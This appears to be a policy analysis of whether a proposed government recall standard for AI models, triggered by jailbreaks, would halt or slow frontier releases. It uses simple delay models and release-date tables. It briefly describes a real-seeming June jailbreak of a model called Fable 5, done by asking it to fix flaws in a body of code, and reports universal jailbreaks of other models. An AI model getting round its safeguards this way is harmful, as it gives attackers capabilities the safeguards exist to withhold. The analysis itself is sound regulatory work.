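Approvals, reporting duties and recall criteria all give developers more work, so some delay is likely. In June, Anthropic predicted that the government's standard would essentially halt new deployments if it were applied to everyone. No independent party appears to have tested that claim.

### Testing the halt argument

Written out in full, the argument has four steps, and Anthropic stated only the first two:

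1. A regulator recalls any model for which someone demonstrates a narrow jailbreak.
2. Narrow jailbreaks can get past every safeguard in the industry.
3. Someone finds one soon after each launch and reports it.
4. Developers stop launching models that they expect to lose almost at once.

The June case supports the third step. Anthropic says that it, the US and UK governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Amazon's researchers still found a way past them within days.

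The fourth step depends on how much of the time customers could actually use a model under such a rule. As a rough guide,

share of time in service = u / (u + r)

Here u is the average number of days before someone demonstrates a jailbreak that triggers a recall, and r is the number of days the model then stays offline. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the controls began, and they lasted 18 days. Anthropic is right if every repair is followed by another such jailbreak three days later and another 18 days offline. Customers would then have the model for 3 days in every 21, or 14% of the time. Hardly anyone would build a product on it, and its successor would face the same risk.

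The recall trigger determines how long a model stays in service between recalls, and the condition for return determines how long each recall lasts. If a jailbreak that met the trigger turned up after every 180 days of service and took 18 days to repair, the model would be in service 91% of the time.

The June trigger was unusually easy to meet. By Anthropic's account, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and other public models found the same flaws without a jailbreak because they didn't block the request. A rule that counted every jailbreak would therefore have required a recall of Fable 5, which had the wider filter, but not of the other models. Fortune (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, one of the models Anthropic named, faced no similar controls. Developers could protect themselves from such a rule by filtering less, which is the opposite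 of what a regulator would want.

| Trigger | Would the June finding have met it? | Likely result if every developer faced it |
|---|---|---|
| Any jailbreak, however minor | Yes | Frequent recalls of well-filtered models, and close to a halt if repairs are slow |
| A jailbreak with a serious capability gain | Only if the technique also worked on hard targets | Occasional recalls of the most capable models |
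| A universal jailbreak | No | Quick recalls of weakly protected models, later ones of the rest |
| Dangerous ability alone, whatever the safeguards | Yes | Most new flagship models need official permission |

A higher threshold for recall doesn't remove the risk. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, so even a rule limited to those might lead to the recall of most models. But recalls would be less frequent than under a lower threshold, and a developer could repair the safeguard and return the model to service.

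A universal jailbreak is also a poor trigger for a recall unless the rule considers how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. In July, FAR.AI found cheap universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score, on which GPT-5 gets 150, Grok 4.5 gets 153.9, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 154.6 and Fable 5 gets 162.5. Jailbreaking the two weaker models probably adds less to attackers' abilities, although Epoch's index measures general ability and not hacking skill.

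A recall trigger based on ability alone is much stricter now than it was in June, even if its threshold is unchanged. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at the Critical level for cybersecurity when it launched them on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In June, officials could describe Mythos as exceptional. A rule requiring recall at that level of ability would now apply to Sol, which OpenAI sells for routine work.

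### A simple model of the delay

If a standard doesn't cause a halt, it may still lengthen the interval between releases. The following model is only an illustration:

new interval = T + d + p × s × L

T is the current number of days between releases, and d is the number of days of work the standard adds before each one. The last term is the average delay from recalls. A regulator recalls a launch with probability p and keeps the model offline for L days, and the developer loses a share s of that time from work on its next model.

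A reasonable value for T is 50 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. That figure covers all developers together, and a single developer may take longer. L is 18, the length of the June controls. The other values are guesses.

| Case | d | p | s | L | New interval |
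|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five days of extra testing | 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 18 | 55.45 days |
| Thirteen days of access for a small group first | 13 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 18 | 63.45 days |
| A 30-day review before each release | 30 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 18 | 80.45 days |
| Every launch recalled, with a quick repair | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 64 days |
| Every launch recalled for six months, with all work stopped | 5 | 1 | 1 | 180 | 235 days |

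In the first case, the interval grows by about 11%, and nearly all of the delay comes from testing. Recalls add less than half a day on average. They would add as much delay as the five days of testing only if a regulator recalled 56% of launches or kept each recalled model offline for 200 days. If every launch were recalled for 18 days, the interval would be 64 days, so releases would slow but not come close to stopping. Only a very long or open-ended time offline (L) would come close to what Anthropic predicted.

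The 30-day case assumes the longest government review that the June executive order allows. The formula probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that work on the next release stops during the review. Suppose a developer finishes models on days 0, 50 and 100, and staff work on the next model during each 30-day review. The models launch on days 30, 80 and 130. Users get each one 30 days later, but releases are still 50 days apart.

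Google's autumn releases followed this pattern. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group on 30 September and released it generally on 13 October. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon went to selected cyber defenders on 28 October, after voluntary testing by the US government. Google released it to everyone on 10 November. For both models, the general release came 13 days after the limited one, the same gap as for GPT-5.6 in the summer. Google nevertheless released four Gemini 4 models in 37 days, because it could prepare one while a small group was trying another.

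The value of p is the hardest to defend. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had launched 44 models in 2026 by 18 November, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). One recall in 44 launches would be about 2%. But many of those models were too small or too weak to worry officials, so the risk for a flagship was higher. A published standard would also change that risk.

There is a little evidence on whether a recall would delay a developer's other models. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. A recall could likewise take people away from the next model. However, the dispute evidently didn't stop all of Anthropic's other work. Epoch's table shows that it released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, the day the controls ended, and the more capable Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

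### Extra caution and fewer surprises

The formula leaves out how developers would change their behaviour once they knew the rules. A developer that fears a recall may test for longer, start with a smaller group of users or widen its filters. Wider filters don't necessarily delay a release and can even allow an earlier one, because the developer doesn't have to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones as carefully. Users then have more harmless requests blocked, which release dates don't measure.

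Developers were already making different choices about filters in November. OpenAI launched the GPT-6.2 models with tighter safeguards, which it admits restrict some legitimate security testing. Anthropic, by contrast, claims that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, according to TecAdmin. So filters that a developer widens in a hurry may become more precise within a few months, though only Anthropic has measured this improvement.

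A published standard could also speed up some releases. Without one, a developer close to launch has a reason to wait and see how officials treat a competitor's model. If the recall trigger were public, the developer could run the relevant tests during development and fix failures before they affected customers. If the condition for returning a model to service were also known, the repair team could tell when its work was finished. Anthropic argues that the lack of a shared measure leaves developers unsure which jailbreaks to fix first, and that a common standard would help companies launch capable models safely. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the point about priorities is sound.

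Surprise shutdowns cause problems of their own. Some customers sought refunds in June, according to ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*. Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider checking users' nationality, tracing where models were built into other software and planning for interruptions. These precautions take staff time even if no other order comes, and clear criteria would make some of them unnecessary.

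Uniform rules may also ease the pressure to race, because a developer that spends five more days on testing falls less far behind if its competitors must do the same. This benefit shrinks if important competitors are exempt, and it could disappear if the rule is vague enough for each company to read it differently. A specific rule with a high threshold for recall would probably cause a modest delay, mostly from testing. Under a vague rule, developers would still have a reason to delay release after finishing the extra testing.

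### Releases before and after the June order

The table below covers each developer's main models up to 18 November and leaves out most smaller versions. The dates come mainly from Epoch's table, which ends on 13 August, and from TecAdmin for October and November. Reuters dated Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September. GPT-5.6, Argon and Carbon appear under their general release dates.

| Developer | Releases in 2026 before 12 June | Releases after 12 June | Days between releases |
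|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June) | Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 Sept), Opus 5.5 (22 Sept), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Before: 70, 42, 12. After: 45, 39, 21, 48 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sept), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | Before: 28, 49. After: 77, 56, 75 |
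| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.5 Flash (19 May) | 3.6 Flash (21 July), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 3.8 Flash (2 Sept), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Carbon (10 Nov), Hydrogen (12 Nov), Neon (18 Nov) | Before: 89. After: 63, 23, 20, 41, 28, 2, 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark (8 Apr) | Muse Spark 1.1 (9 July), 1.2 (5 Aug) | After: 92, 27 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (17 Feb), 4.3 Beta (17 Apr) | Grok 4.5 (8 July), 4.6 (12 Aug) | Before: 59. After: 82, 35 |

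The first interval after the order begins with a release before it, so part of that wait had already passed by 12 June.

Anthropic, the only developer to have a model recalled, kept almost the same pace, with an average interval between releases of 41 days before the order and 38 after it. OpenAI slowed from 39 days to 69. Google sped up, but the comparison is rough because its Flash models are a cheaper line.

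Releases became more frequent. Epoch lists 20 models from these five companies between 1 January and 12 June, or one every eight days, and 12 between 13 June and 13 August, or one every five days. These totals include every version, even small ones. The pace increased again in the autumn, when Amar Ujala counted 12 models from four of the companies in the six weeks from 7 October.

One detail in Epoch's dates does fit a short-lived effect of the order. Between Fable 5 on 9 June and Sonnet 5 on 30 June, none of the five companies made a model generally available. That was their longest gap since early February; the next longest was 16 days. Then xAI, OpenAI and Meta all launched models on 8 or 9 July, just over a week after the controls ended. OpenAI had been waiting for the government's approval. xAI and Meta may have been waiting to see how the dispute ended, but the dates don't confirm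 this, and three companies could easily launch in the same week by chance.

Another way to measure the pace is to count only models that set a record on Epoch's index. Between February and June, these models came out 28, 49 and 47 days apart. Epoch's table runs to 13 August and shows no new record after Fable 5. The next candidate is Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5. The table doesn't score it, but *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage* reports that it beat Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers two days after Fable 5.1, so the gap between records was probably at least 84 days.

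That gap depends on the edition of the index. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Opus 5 scored 161.6, both slightly below Fable 5. The 90% confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so either model might have been better than Fable 5. Epoch had earlier scored Fable 5 at 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, which would mean that Fable 5 never held the record. On 11 July, The Aggregate Digest (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the new leader. On those earlier scores, the gaps would be 77 days from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol and then 54 days to Fable 5.1.

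### Separating the order from other causes

An 84-day gap between record-setting models would be the longest in well over a year, but it wouldn't be extraordinary. Epoch's September data contain 12 such gaps from September 2024 to June 2026, ranging from 16 to 104 days and averaging 53. Two were longer than 84 days, both before April 2025, and no later gap exceeded 61 days.

OpenAI's training pauses are another possible explanation, but only for the later months. The company announced its two-week pause on 18 August, so the pause can't explain why nobody set a clear record in late June or July. It could have delayed GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, by up to two weeks, or not at all if Astra's training was already complete.

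The pauses matter much more for the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. During that time OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release would have split the interval in two. OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow releases. None of this involved jailbreaks or a government recall.

The order could have affected OpenAI's summer release more directly. GPT-5.6 reached the public 77 days after GPT-5.5, up from 49 days for the previous interval. The government's request for a limited release accounts for at most 13 of the extra 28 days, so at least 15 had some other cause. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing anyway.

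Timing makes the order's effect hard to isolate. Models released in July were nearly finished on 12 June, so the order could have changed only the last steps before their launch. If it led developers to plan fewer or later models, the effect would appear from autumn onwards, when OpenAI's pauses were also affecting release dates. The government's voluntary testing framework, complete by August, is another possible cause of any change in that period.

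The record is also too short and irregular to reveal a modest slowdown. The standard deviation of the 12 gaps is about 26 days. The usual formula for the number of observations needed to compare two averages is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to be detected. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level. For the 5.45-day delay in the first case above, n is about 365 gaps before the standard and as many after it, which would take a century. A 30-day delay would need about 12 gaps on each side, or more than two and a half years of data after the change.

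Releases continued after one abrupt recall, both across the industry and at the company concerned. This doesn't refute Anthropic's prediction, because the government never applied the June standard to all developers. It also doesn't show that a good standard would be harmless. A better test would need a published rule with a start date and a capability threshold. Researchers could then compare developers above the threshold with those below it, before and after the rule took effect.

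### Who gains and who loses

Large developers are more likely to reach a recall trigger based on serious capability gain, since they build the most capable models. They can also withstand a recall more easily. In June Anthropic lost two models and kept selling the rest, including Opus 4.8. It could also move staff from other parts of the company to work on safeguards.

Large companies increasingly sell the most dangerous abilities separately. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its checks. If recall criteria treated vetted and public access separately, these developers could keep serving vetted customers while they repaired a public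 model, an option the June order did not give Anthropic.

A capability-based trigger would exempt most small developers. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released two models in July, and the better one scored 150.2 on Epoch's index, 12 points below Fable 5. A trigger that counted any jailbreak would treat Thinking Machines and the developer of Fable 5 alike, but it would hurt the start-up more, because a company with one main product could lose nearly all its income during a recall. The average delay in the interval model is misleading for such a company, because a 5% chance of 18 days without revenue may be a 5% chance of going out of business.

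Strict testing requirements could also favour large companies by making it expensive to catch up. A small developer approaching the threshold would have to pay for safeguards and expert testers before it earned anything from the new model. A regulator could reduce that cost by providing the test set and some of the computing power.

Open-weight developers can't recall their models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A recall rule that applied only to hosted models would therefore delay attackers' access to a new ability by roughly four months, after which many could get it from a downloaded model. Jailbreaking a hosted model with the same ability would then not let attackers do anything new, so hosted developers would face a lower risk of recall.

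Licences give open-weight developers a little control. Mistral, a French developer, published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October. FORSMILE reports that anyone may run the model for their own use, but that a company needs a separate commercial licence to sell access to it through an API. Mistral might use that licence to stop commercial hosting of a dangerous model, but Mistral couldn't stop people who run their own copies, and attackers would probably ignore the licence.

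American developers worry most about losing ground to China. During the quiet weeks of June, the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai released Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM-5.2. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. At the current rate of progress of 14 points a year, a seven-month gap equals about 8 points.

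The interval model roughly estimates how quickly a US standard could use up that lead. Suppose each American release brings the same improvement as before, and Chinese developers keep gaining 14 points a year. If the interval grows from 50 days to 55.45, American progress falls to 12.6 points a year, and the lead lasts almost six years. If it grows to 80.45 days, progress falls to 8.7 points a year, and the lead lasts about a year and a half. The lead would probably last longer in both cases, because a developer that waits longer usually releases a better model, and Chinese developers learn partly from American ones. Still, these estimates suggest that competition with China is a much stronger argument against a long review that stops other work than against the recall criteria.
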